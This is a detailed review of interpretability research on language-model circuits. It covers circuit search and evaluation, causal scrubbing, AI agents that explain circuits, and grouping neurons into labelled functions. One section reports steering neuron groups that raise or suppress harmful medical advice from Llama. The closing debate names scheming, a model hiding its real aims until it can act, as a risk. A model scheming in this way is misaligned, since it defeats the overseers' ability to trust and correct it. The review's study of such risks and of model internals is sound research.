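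A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference.

The study also shows how an evaluation can hide the disagreement between circuits. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, not just the edges the search selected. Doing so raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because information could flow through edges outside the circuit.

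The circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLPs, so the model could still treat rare words differently at particular positions or in particular features. At this level of detail, the many circuits look like noisy samples of one mechanism with some redundancy.

### One task, several mechanisms

Sometimes circuits differ because the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that a standard search can combine these mechanisms into one circuit without any loss of faithfulness.

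The researchers mixed addition problems with prompts that list which box each object is in and end with a sentence about one box's contents for the model to complete. They extracted circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured each circuit's sufficiency on each task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on box contents |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
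| Box contents only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits hardly work on each other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both. The mixed circuit shares 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, and 55% with only the other. Someone who didn't know the dataset contained two tasks might look for a single algorithm in the mixed circuit.

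The same can happen between variants of what people call one task. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and compared 136 pairs of variants in three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on questions about the first item but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

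The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Pairs in which only one circuit worked are harder to interpret, since one circuit might contain the whole mechanism and the other only part of it.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) found a similar pattern in how Gemma-2 2B adds numbers. Sun divided the problems into 64 groups by how many digits each number had, then ranked the edges for each group by the effect of ablating them. Linking groups whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families. Problems that put the longer number first were in a different family from those that put it second, though the order makes no difference to the sum. In some cases, swapping the numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

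The number of families depends on the cut-off. At 0.4 there is one, and near 1 every group is its own family, so Sun's figures don't show that the model has exactly five addition mechanisms. They do connect differences in circuits to differences in accuracy, which the experiments of Chen and colleagues don't.

### Grouping prompts before searching

Data-driven circuit discovery tries to separate the mechanisms by clustering prompts before the search, without changing the search itself. It calculates how important each edge is on each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns of importance, and extracts a circuit from each group.

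When the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The circuits extracted from these clusters worked well only on their own task, whereas circuits from random groups of prompts worked on both.

Within a task, the results were weaker. Clustering put the variants into different groups for all seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred. The resulting circuits worked on clearly different variants in four of the seven pairs and showed a weaker pattern in a fifth. A random split of the prompts produced such a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. Clustering can suggest where a task might contain several mechanisms, but researchers still have to test each suggestion. In these tests, the researchers told the method how many groups to look for, which they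 would not know for a new behaviour.

### Certifying circuits against changes in the prompts

Small changes to the prompts can produce a different circuit even when the task stays the same. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 paper by Méloux and others, which found that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that EAP-IG found. Chen and colleagues found that changing only the names in indirect-object sentences changed the circuits that edge attribution patching found.

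Anani and colleagues address this by voting. They make 1,000 copies of the dataset, delete each prompt from each copy with probability p, and run the search on every copy. They keep a component if they can be confident that the search would include it in more than a share τ of such copies. For kept components, they prove that the decision stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

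r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.95 and each run deleting about 60% of the prompts (p = 0.6), the guarantee covers one change (r = 1). To cover 59 changes with the same τ, each run would have to delete about 99% of the prompts, which requires a large dataset. Anani and colleagues reused calculations between runs, which kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

Applying this to EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small reduced the smallest circuit with the best accuracy from 30% of the edges to 12.9% for indirect-object identification, and from 4% to 1% for Greater-Than. Both methods reached 100% accuracy. On a harder version of the indirect-object task, which used different prompts from those in the search, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

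The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, while the full model was 7% accurate. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100%. A circuit that is so much more accurate than the model may also be a poor guide to what the model does.

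The guarantee covers the stability of a search but not the correctness of its result. If a search makes the same mistake on nearly every copy of the dataset, the vote will certify that mistake. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the ablation method or the objective, which made a large difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) was an earlier attempt to set standards. The researchers tested six circuits, two of them from transformers compiled from known programs. They asked whether each circuit performed the same as the full model, whether removing it destroyed all the information about the task, and whether every edge was needed.

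To test whether the circuit needed a particular edge, they added a random path to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. Repeating this many times showed how large an effect to expect from an edge the circuit doesn't need. An edge in the original circuit failed the test if removing it had no larger effect than expected from an unneeded edge.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. A small circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the last two, and one for Python documentation strings passed only the last. The circuits for indirect objects and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small failed all three. Removing about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, did not reduce faithfulness.

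These circuits were still far better than random ones. The ones for indirect objects and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But we can't choose between two circuits by comparing them with random ones when both are much better than random, as A and B are.

### Tests that could choose between rival circuits

A more direct test is to remove the edges that only one of the two circuits contains. In Chen and colleagues' example, 1,062 edges belong only to A and 1,193 only to B. A researcher could patch each set in the otherwise intact model, using activations from other prompts to avoid the damage that setting activations to zero can cause. If patching the edges unique to A stops the behaviour and patching those unique to B doesn't, the model relies on A. If neither has much effect, the shared edges or a backup may be enough to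 produce the behaviour.

Rival circuits can also differ in how closely their components' behavior matches that of the same components in the full model. A head that attends to one name in the model but spreads its attention evenly in the circuit probably has a different function there. Drori used this kind of comparison to show that a node had different roles in a pruned circuit and in the full model.

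New prompts can provide further evidence if rival circuits predict different answers. Suppose the three-edge chain works by counting names. In "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary was hot and Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so the chain should lower the score of "Mary" more and choose "John". If the full model chooses "Mary", the model isn't just counting names, even though the chain is right on 86.7% of the original prompts.

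## Whether the roles given to components and groups can be tested

Researchers who have settled on one circuit can still be wrong about what its parts do, and sufficiency and necessity scores won't reveal the mistake. To test a role, they have to use its description to predict the result of a new experiment, and then run the experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and several operations can be consistent with the same ablation result.

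Hu and colleagues note that silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region impairs it only temporarily. Sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Ablating an attention head can mislead in a similar way, because later heads react to the change. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they have in mind and predict where the effect of an intervention should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

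### How causal scrubbing tests a role

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) provides the most systematic test of this kind. A researcher writes the explanation as a small graph in which each node computes a named property of the input. The researcher then matches each node to a part of the network. In one example, the network receives three numbers. Part A supposedly computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B whether the second is, and part D whether either condition holds. In this explanation, the third number and part C are irrelevant.

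If this is right, two kinds of swap should leave the network's performance unchanged.

- Replace a part's activation with its activation on another input that has the same named property. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so A's activations on them should be interchangeable.
- Replace anything that is supposedly irrelevant with its activation on a random input.

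Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation permits, all in the same run. It starts at the output and works backwards. For each node in the explanation, it draws a random input that agrees with the original on that node's property, and then does the same for the nodes that feed into it. By the end, different parts of the network are working from different inputs. The result is

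performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no damage on average.

An ordinary sufficiency test, like the one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), changes only what lies outside the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* points out that causal scrubbing also intervenes on the connections inside the circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore describe causal scrubbing as a test of a circuit together with the roles of its nodes, whereas standard circuit discovery tests only whether a path matters. Causal scrubbing can still suffer from a circularity that *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* acknowledges,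 in which researchers check a circuit with the same ablations they used to find it. Redwood Research suggests revising an explanation while monitoring its score, but the final score is then not an independent check.

### Scrubbing the quotation circuit

In the invented circuit that closes quotations, the head might copy either the opening quotation mark or the latest one. When every prompt contains exactly one mark, both explanations permit the same swaps and get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data.

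Adding prompts with apostrophes distinguishes the two explanations. The opening-mark explanation permits a swap between `"it is late` and `"it's late`, because both open with a double mark, but the latest-mark explanation doesn't. If the head copies the latest mark, the swap changes the mark that the model uses to close the first string from double to single, which shows that the opening-mark explanation is wrong.

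The average score could still hide the error. Suppose half of the double-quoted prompts contain an apostrophe. The model closes these wrongly and the others correctly, so its accuracy on double-quoted prompts is 50%. Under the opening-mark explanation, each prompt gets its activation from a prompt that is equally likely to have an apostrophe or not. The model is now right half the time on both kinds of prompt, so its accuracy is still 50%. To find the error, a researcher has to check whether the model's answer to each prompt is the same as before the swaps. Causal scrubbing allows this, since researchers can measure any property of the output instead of the loss.

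### How well explanations survive scrubbing

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. According to the explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information. One claim was that head 0.0 computes the proportion of opening brackets and passes it to heads 1.0 and 2.0.

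| Explanation tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, plus the inputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, plus the inputs of head 2.1 | 84% |
| Roles of the three heads, plus the inputs of all three | 72% |

The last explanation is the most detailed and has the lowest score. It permits more swaps, combining up to 51 different inputs in one run, so it has more ways to fail. The percentages are therefore hard to compare between explanations with different levels of detail.

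The same difficulty affects the second test, on induction in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. An induction head continues repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" it predicts "B". In the simplest account, the head's keys carry information about the previous token, and its queries and values come directly from the token embeddings. This account recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research then revised it so that the head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, more information could reach the queries and values, and three earlier heads were treated as a special case. The revised account recovered 86%. Some of this improvement may come from describing the model better, but some may come from claiming less, because each path added to the explanation rules out some swaps, and an explanation that permitted no swaps would score 100% without explaining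 anything.

With a more detailed explanation, the test can also distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. An explanation that treats sorting a list as one node fits any algorithm that sorts correctly. A reply to the blog post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* notes that if the explanation instead divides quicksort into several nodes and matches each to a part of the model, it should fail on a model that uses merge sort.

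Few explanations of language models do well under causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues report that even the circuits in their weight-sparse models are not fully faithful by this standard. They used mean ablation instead, because even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy. In a later review, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, and that the team's results on indirect-object identification were mediocre. The reviewer suspects that few people built on the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. A reply to the review lists several successes on toy models, including one that performs modular arithmetic. Barez and colleagues' survey still describes causal scrubbing as one of two popular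 ways to validate a mechanism, along with interchange interventions.

### Agents that explain published circuits

Scrubbing needs an explanation to test, and people take a long time to write one. Two studies in 2026 gave finished circuits to AI agents, which are language models that choose and run their own experiments, and asked them to work out the roles.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six published circuits. Two perform indirect object identification, and the other four compare years, complete acronyms, name the colours of objects and track which object is in which box. The largest has 64 heads. For each circuit, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received 20 prompts and a list of the components.

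The agent studied one component at a time. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations between prompts it had written, and use the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into next-token predictions. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to help decide between them. It settled on a description after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which published role each description matched best.

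The agent's descriptions came fairly close to the published roles, but overall they were no closer than those from a much simpler baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote a description in one step. Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing only the final answers ignores the agent's main advantage, which is that it tested its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt and revised them. That may be true, but better experiments ought to lead to better descriptions eventually. If the agent's experiments don't improve its score, either they aren't informative or the published roles are a poor standard.

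There is some evidence that the published roles are a poor standard. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. They also found several heads in the box-tracking circuit that did not consistently fit their published role. An agent scored against the published roles would lose marks for describing such heads accurately.

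### Memorised answers

Agents may also have memorized the published roles. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small along with their roles. Its lists of name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads match those of Wang and colleagues. Among the early and middle roles, its only mistake was to add heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

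Claude knew the published roles, but this was easy to miss. During the experiments, it didn't mention recognising the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and it didn't reproduce the roles perfectly.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of themselves:

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

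Accuracy fell substantially once the noise level α was above 0.7, so Claude was not ignoring the experimental results. At lower levels of noise, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have seen the pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers separately swap the query and key weights (where a head attends) and the value and output weights (what it writes), and measure how much the next-token predictions change. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

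dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the predictions before and after a swap.

They then score each way of grouping the heads with the silhouette, which for a single head is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the head scores 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads in a circuit.

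| Circuit | Published groups | Agent, average run | One-step baseline, average run | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colours of objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The published groups score higher than random ones on every circuit, so they reflect, at least partly, which heads are interchangeable. But their scores are low, especially on the colour task. The automatic groupings usually score between the published and random ones, but individual runs vary a lot, and the best acronym grouping from each system scored 0.30, well above the published one. In four of the five circuits, groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the published groups.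 The exception was the Pythia circuit, which showed no such relationship.

The weight-swapping test can reveal that a group mixes different roles, but it doesn't check whether the group's name describes its role correctly. If a researcher swapped the labels "name movers" and "S-inhibition heads", every score would stay the same. Two heads that hardly affect the predictions would also look interchangeable, even if their roles differed. And two heads with the same role could look different if they use different input formats, which is plausible for heads in distant layers. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

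### Circuits whose roles are known in advance

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid disputed and memorised answers by using circuits built from known programs. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers with 163 components to explain. Each transformer began as a short program that a compiler turned into a model. These models were then retrained for an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, to make their weights more natural while keeping each component's job the same. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task because agents might remember it.

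In one circuit, the model computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given "c, x, a", it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and a head in the second layer averages the results. An agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It has to give each component one of five tags (here, "indicator" for the MLP and "aggregator" for the head), describe in a sentence or two what it does, and infer the overall task.

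The agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It inspects activations and attention patterns, proposes a role, and plans and runs an intervention to test it. If the evidence counts against the role, HyVE proposes another, up to three in total. It doesn't see the list of tags until it has finished investigating, so the list can't limit its hypotheses.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
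|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks inferred correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of test plans, from 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing can also score well. An agent that called every component a "mapper", the most common tag, would be right 44% of the time. The benchmark has 43 attention components, and 43 components are tagged "aggregator" or "router". If those tags apply only to attention components, an agent that called every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right 64% of the time. Qwen's 67% would be barely better than this, and even Claude's 79% would be a modest improvement.

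The description scores are more informative, because a description has to specify what the component does in its task. Two language models marked each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower mark counted. Their marks agreed well with those of human raters on a sample. HyVE's descriptions earned at best 59% of the available marks, on circuits with only two components on average.

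### Where the agents' tests went wrong

On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations. The models were worse at testing these hypotheses. In a circuit that flags spam words, one agent proposed that an MLP combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the MLP and ablate a neuron to see whether performance fell. A drop would show that the MLP matters, but not that it combines information.

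Other tests were well designed but never ran. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its code failed, often because it mishandled arrays of activations or misused the helper functions. Claude's code was reliable, but its plans were weaker. Newer models have since overtaken all four and will probably make fewer coding errors, but planning an experiment that could refute the hypothesis is a separate skill.

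Khan and colleagues measured how much the tests contributed by running HyVE without them. The quality of the descriptions fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, so most of what HyVE got right came from good guesses based on activations. They argue that even a correct guess should not count as a mechanistic explanation until someone has tested it. Their own scores don't reflect this, because a lucky guess scores the same as a well-tested description.

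Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, inferred the task correctly for 77% of 31 circuits when given no fixed procedure, the same rate as HyVE. But it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observing the model, and in 4 it never loaded the model because the examples were enough to work out the task. Correctly inferring what a circuit does overall is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands its parts.

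Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from an ordinary model, in which ten components of Llama-3-8B help to add three numbers. Some heads in the circuit seem to carry the answer when viewed through the logit lens, although ablating them has little effect. Three people rated each description against reference roles that Khan and colleagues had worked out through their own interventions.

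| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's result is encouraging, particularly since the circuit was published after these models' training cutoffs. But Gemini, which had the best description score on the benchmark, was wrong about seven of the ten components. It often treated activations that only correlated with the answer as causes of it. This is one small circuit, but the results suggest that success on compiled programs may not carry over to ordinary models, where misleading correlations are more common.

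### Grouping features by their causes and effects

Larger circuits have too many nodes for people to read a description of each, so researchers also give roles to groups of nodes. Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. *ADAG* automates this work for circuits made of MLP neurons. Clustering nodes by connection strength can put successive steps of a computation into one group, so ADAG instead groups neurons by what drives them and what they drive.

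1. **Trace the circuit.** Score each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the model's top five logits, and discard those that contribute less than 0.5% of the total. This is the tracing method of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.
2. **Build a profile.** For a neuron with activation f, calculate the input attribution xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ for every token i in the prompt, and the output contribution f · ∂yⱼ/∂f for every candidate output j. Here xᵢ is the token's embedding and yⱼ is the output's logit.
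3. **Cluster the neurons.** On each prompt, let a be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input attributions and c that of their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. The neurons' similarity is 2ac / (a + c), averaged over the prompts where both appear. Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into as many groups as the researcher asks for.
4. **Describe the groups.** A language model writes several descriptions of each group's average profile. Another model tries to predict the profile from each description, and the description whose predictions correlate best with the true profile wins.

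The formula in step 3 is a harmonic mean, so it is high only when both similarities are high. If two neurons respond to the same tokens (a = 0.9) but affect the output differently (c = 0.1), their combined similarity is 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5.

Profiles also capture influences missed by the usual method, which is to describe a neuron by the words on which it is most active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on text further back.

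The researchers tested ADAG on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every output, compared with about 10% of pairs when an ordinary clustering algorithm used the same profiles. But ADAG's groups had a silhouette score of only 0.19, based on similarity between profiles, so many neurons lie near the boundary between groups.

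A test of the descriptions compared ADAG's with a human expert's on eight groups that people had chosen by hand. For input attributions, the profiles predicted from ADAG's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true profiles, compared with 0.78 for the expert's. For output contributions, the correlations were 0.81 for ADAG and 0.65 for the expert. ADAG had an advantage because it kept the best of 20 attempts according to this same score.

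### Labels that steering contradicts

The researchers also changed the activations of whole groups to see whether the effects matched the groups' labels. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels well, though removing most other groups had little effect.

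A harder case involved a prompt that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses. The user in the prompt complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over, and is in a hurry. ADAG used many variants of the prompt to cluster the neurons into 20 groups, and the researchers then removed or doubled each group's activations.

| Label of the group | Harmful advice after removal | Harmful advice after doubling |
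|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the group labelled "pills safety redirect" made harmful advice much more common, as its label suggests. This is an impressive result for a group of only 13 neurons. But on the most natural reading, two other labels are wrong about the direction of the effect. Removing "medication safety deflection" stopped the harmful advice completely, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" made it twice as common. Going by the labels, the first removal should have made the model less safe and the second should have made it safer.

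How ADAG computed the profiles may explain the mismatch. ADAG traced each circuit from the last token before the model's reply, so the profiles describe effects on how the reply begins, but whether the advice is harmful depends on the whole reply. The profiles also use gradients, which can give misleading estimates of the effect of a change as large as removing a group. The labels accurately summarize only the quantities that ADAG measured.

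### Language models that group features by description

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a simpler method that ignores the graph's edges when forming groups. The features come from Gemma-2 2B transcoders. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five pieces of text that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups and assigns the rest in batches. Finally, it renames unclear groups, merges equivalent ones and drops any that seem irrelevant. The procedure costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

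The instructions require GPT-5 mini to make some judgements about function. It has to separate features for a concept from features that promote the word for it, and leave most grammatical features out of the groups.

The researchers compared the results with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. A language model received a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In a second test, it had to pick the five pieces of text out of ten that activate features in the group.

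| Groups | Correct features | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 67% | 82% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 81% | 82% |
| Automatic, all features | 93% | 83% |
| Random | 22% | 55% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same descriptions that the test uses. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their place in the graph. The text test uses real text and shows almost no difference between the two kinds of group. So the automatic groups are about as coherent as those made by people and take far less work to make.

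The researchers also tried 100 questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas as the state containing Dallas. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely and amplifying it made the right answer more likely, so the groups did affect the answer and weren't just plausibly named.

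The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research on a different model found that the model adds numbers in two ways at once, by estimating the rough size of the answer and by working out single digits exactly. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of the 1,885 groups the method produced had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "digit 1" or "plus sign". Yet in a sample of 20 of the graphs for these prompts, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. A group of features that respond to the digit 1 is easy to recognise, so it can score well on both tests even if it explains nothing about how the model adds.

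### Whether the groups are functions or summaries

ADAG's groups are closer to functions, because it only groups neurons that resemble each other in both their causes and their effects. The groups that GPT-5 mini forms mainly summarize what features respond to or promote. Its procedure doesn't use a feature's layer, position in the prompt or connections, so two features could end up in one group even if one drives the other.

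Summaries can still be useful for finding things to study. The GPT-5 mini method was run on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and another language model picked out ten graphs for people to inspect. Two were interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water, and the model went on to write about the Flathead River. The model may have been planning ahead, which the paper offers as a hypothesis.

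The type of node also affects what share of a graph can be summarised. On the questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini put 60% of the nodes into groups when they were transcoder features, but 22% when the researchers used MLP neurons instead. They take this as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clear concept, which counts against Cammarata's view that ordinary neurons are already readable. But they also kept many more neurons than features in each graph, so some of the extra neurons may have been less relevant.

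Both studies test their groups by turning them up or down, which shows that a group affects the output and sometimes in which direction. Swapping activations between prompts would be a better test of function. If a group represents the state, replacing its activations in the question about Dallas with those from a question about Houston should leave the answer as Austin, because both cities are in Texas. Activations from a question about Los Angeles should change the answer to Sacramento. A group that represents the city would fail the Houston test if the rest of the model depends on which city the question is about. Swapping the activations of a group that only helps to produce some capital would not change the answer to Sacramento.

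### Claims that the tests can refute, and claims beyond their reach

A claim about a component's role is easiest to refute when it applies to inputs that researchers can collect or write. For example, the claim that head 2.6 attends to the previous token failed on ordinary text. Swaps can refute the claim that a head carries the type of the opening mark, and steering can refute the claim that a group makes a model safer.

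Some claims specify conditions that are too rare to test this way. Redwood Research gives the example of a passage with a particular first name at three positions and a particular last name at three others. A large sample of the web probably contains only one such passage, so there is nothing to swap it with. Properties that vary continuously cause a similar problem, because causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs with exactly the same value. Researchers could relax this rule or write new inputs, but would then have to decide how similar two inputs must be.

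Claims that an explanation is complete are harder to test. Suppose an explanation of the indirect-object task omits the negative name movers, which lower the right name's score. Causal scrubbing then replaces their activations with those from random prompts, so they no longer lower that score. This may improve the model's performance, which can offset the loss from scrubbing other parts that the explanation also omits. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the explanation's score most, since a complete explanation should leave nothing important to add.

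Researchers can give every component the right role and still be wrong about how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it didn't recover before the movement was due. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown by itself. The agents in both circuit studies examined one component at a time, and the scores for their descriptions don't test for this kind of dependence.

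## Whether practical uses need a full characterisation

Working out what every part of a circuit does, and how the parts depend on one another, can take much longer than finding the circuit. Researchers disagree about how much of this work is worth doing. Supporters of ambitious interpretability want to understand neural networks completely and expect safety benefits to follow. Those who favour pragmatic interpretability start from a practical problem and study the model's internals only as far as solving it requires. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly took the pragmatic side in December 2025, and Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later.

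### The case for complete understanding

The ambitious side includes some of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers. They argue that a model's behaviour often fits several explanations. A model that passes every safety test may be safe, or it may be scheming, which means hiding its real aims until it can act on them. They compare this to debugging software, where programmers who print a few values while a program runs learn a little from each one but can easily form the wrong picture. When they use a debugger, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong.

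Another argument concerns future models, which will probably differ a lot from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes to the model would break it.

The researchers cite smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, and it leaves the MLPs unexplained. In a weight-sparse model, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour that they consider roughly as complex. The comparison favours the weight-sparse model, because OpenAI didn't build GPT-2 Small to be readable. The researchers' next goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which they hope would contain recurring patterns that make larger models easier to interpret.

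Supporters of full characterisation admit that nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, but they think researchers can still measure progress towards it. One test replaces a feature's activations with activations simulated from its description, and another is causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero in the strictest versions of such tests. Supporters conclude that the field has room to improve and should reward rigour more, but the scores could also mean that the goal is out of reach.

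Critics doubt that a full characterisation of a large model makes sense as a goal, since no person could hold all the detail in mind. A weaker goal is to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, a researcher must still show that no unexamined part of the model changes it. The backup and negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit show why this is hard in practice. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp.

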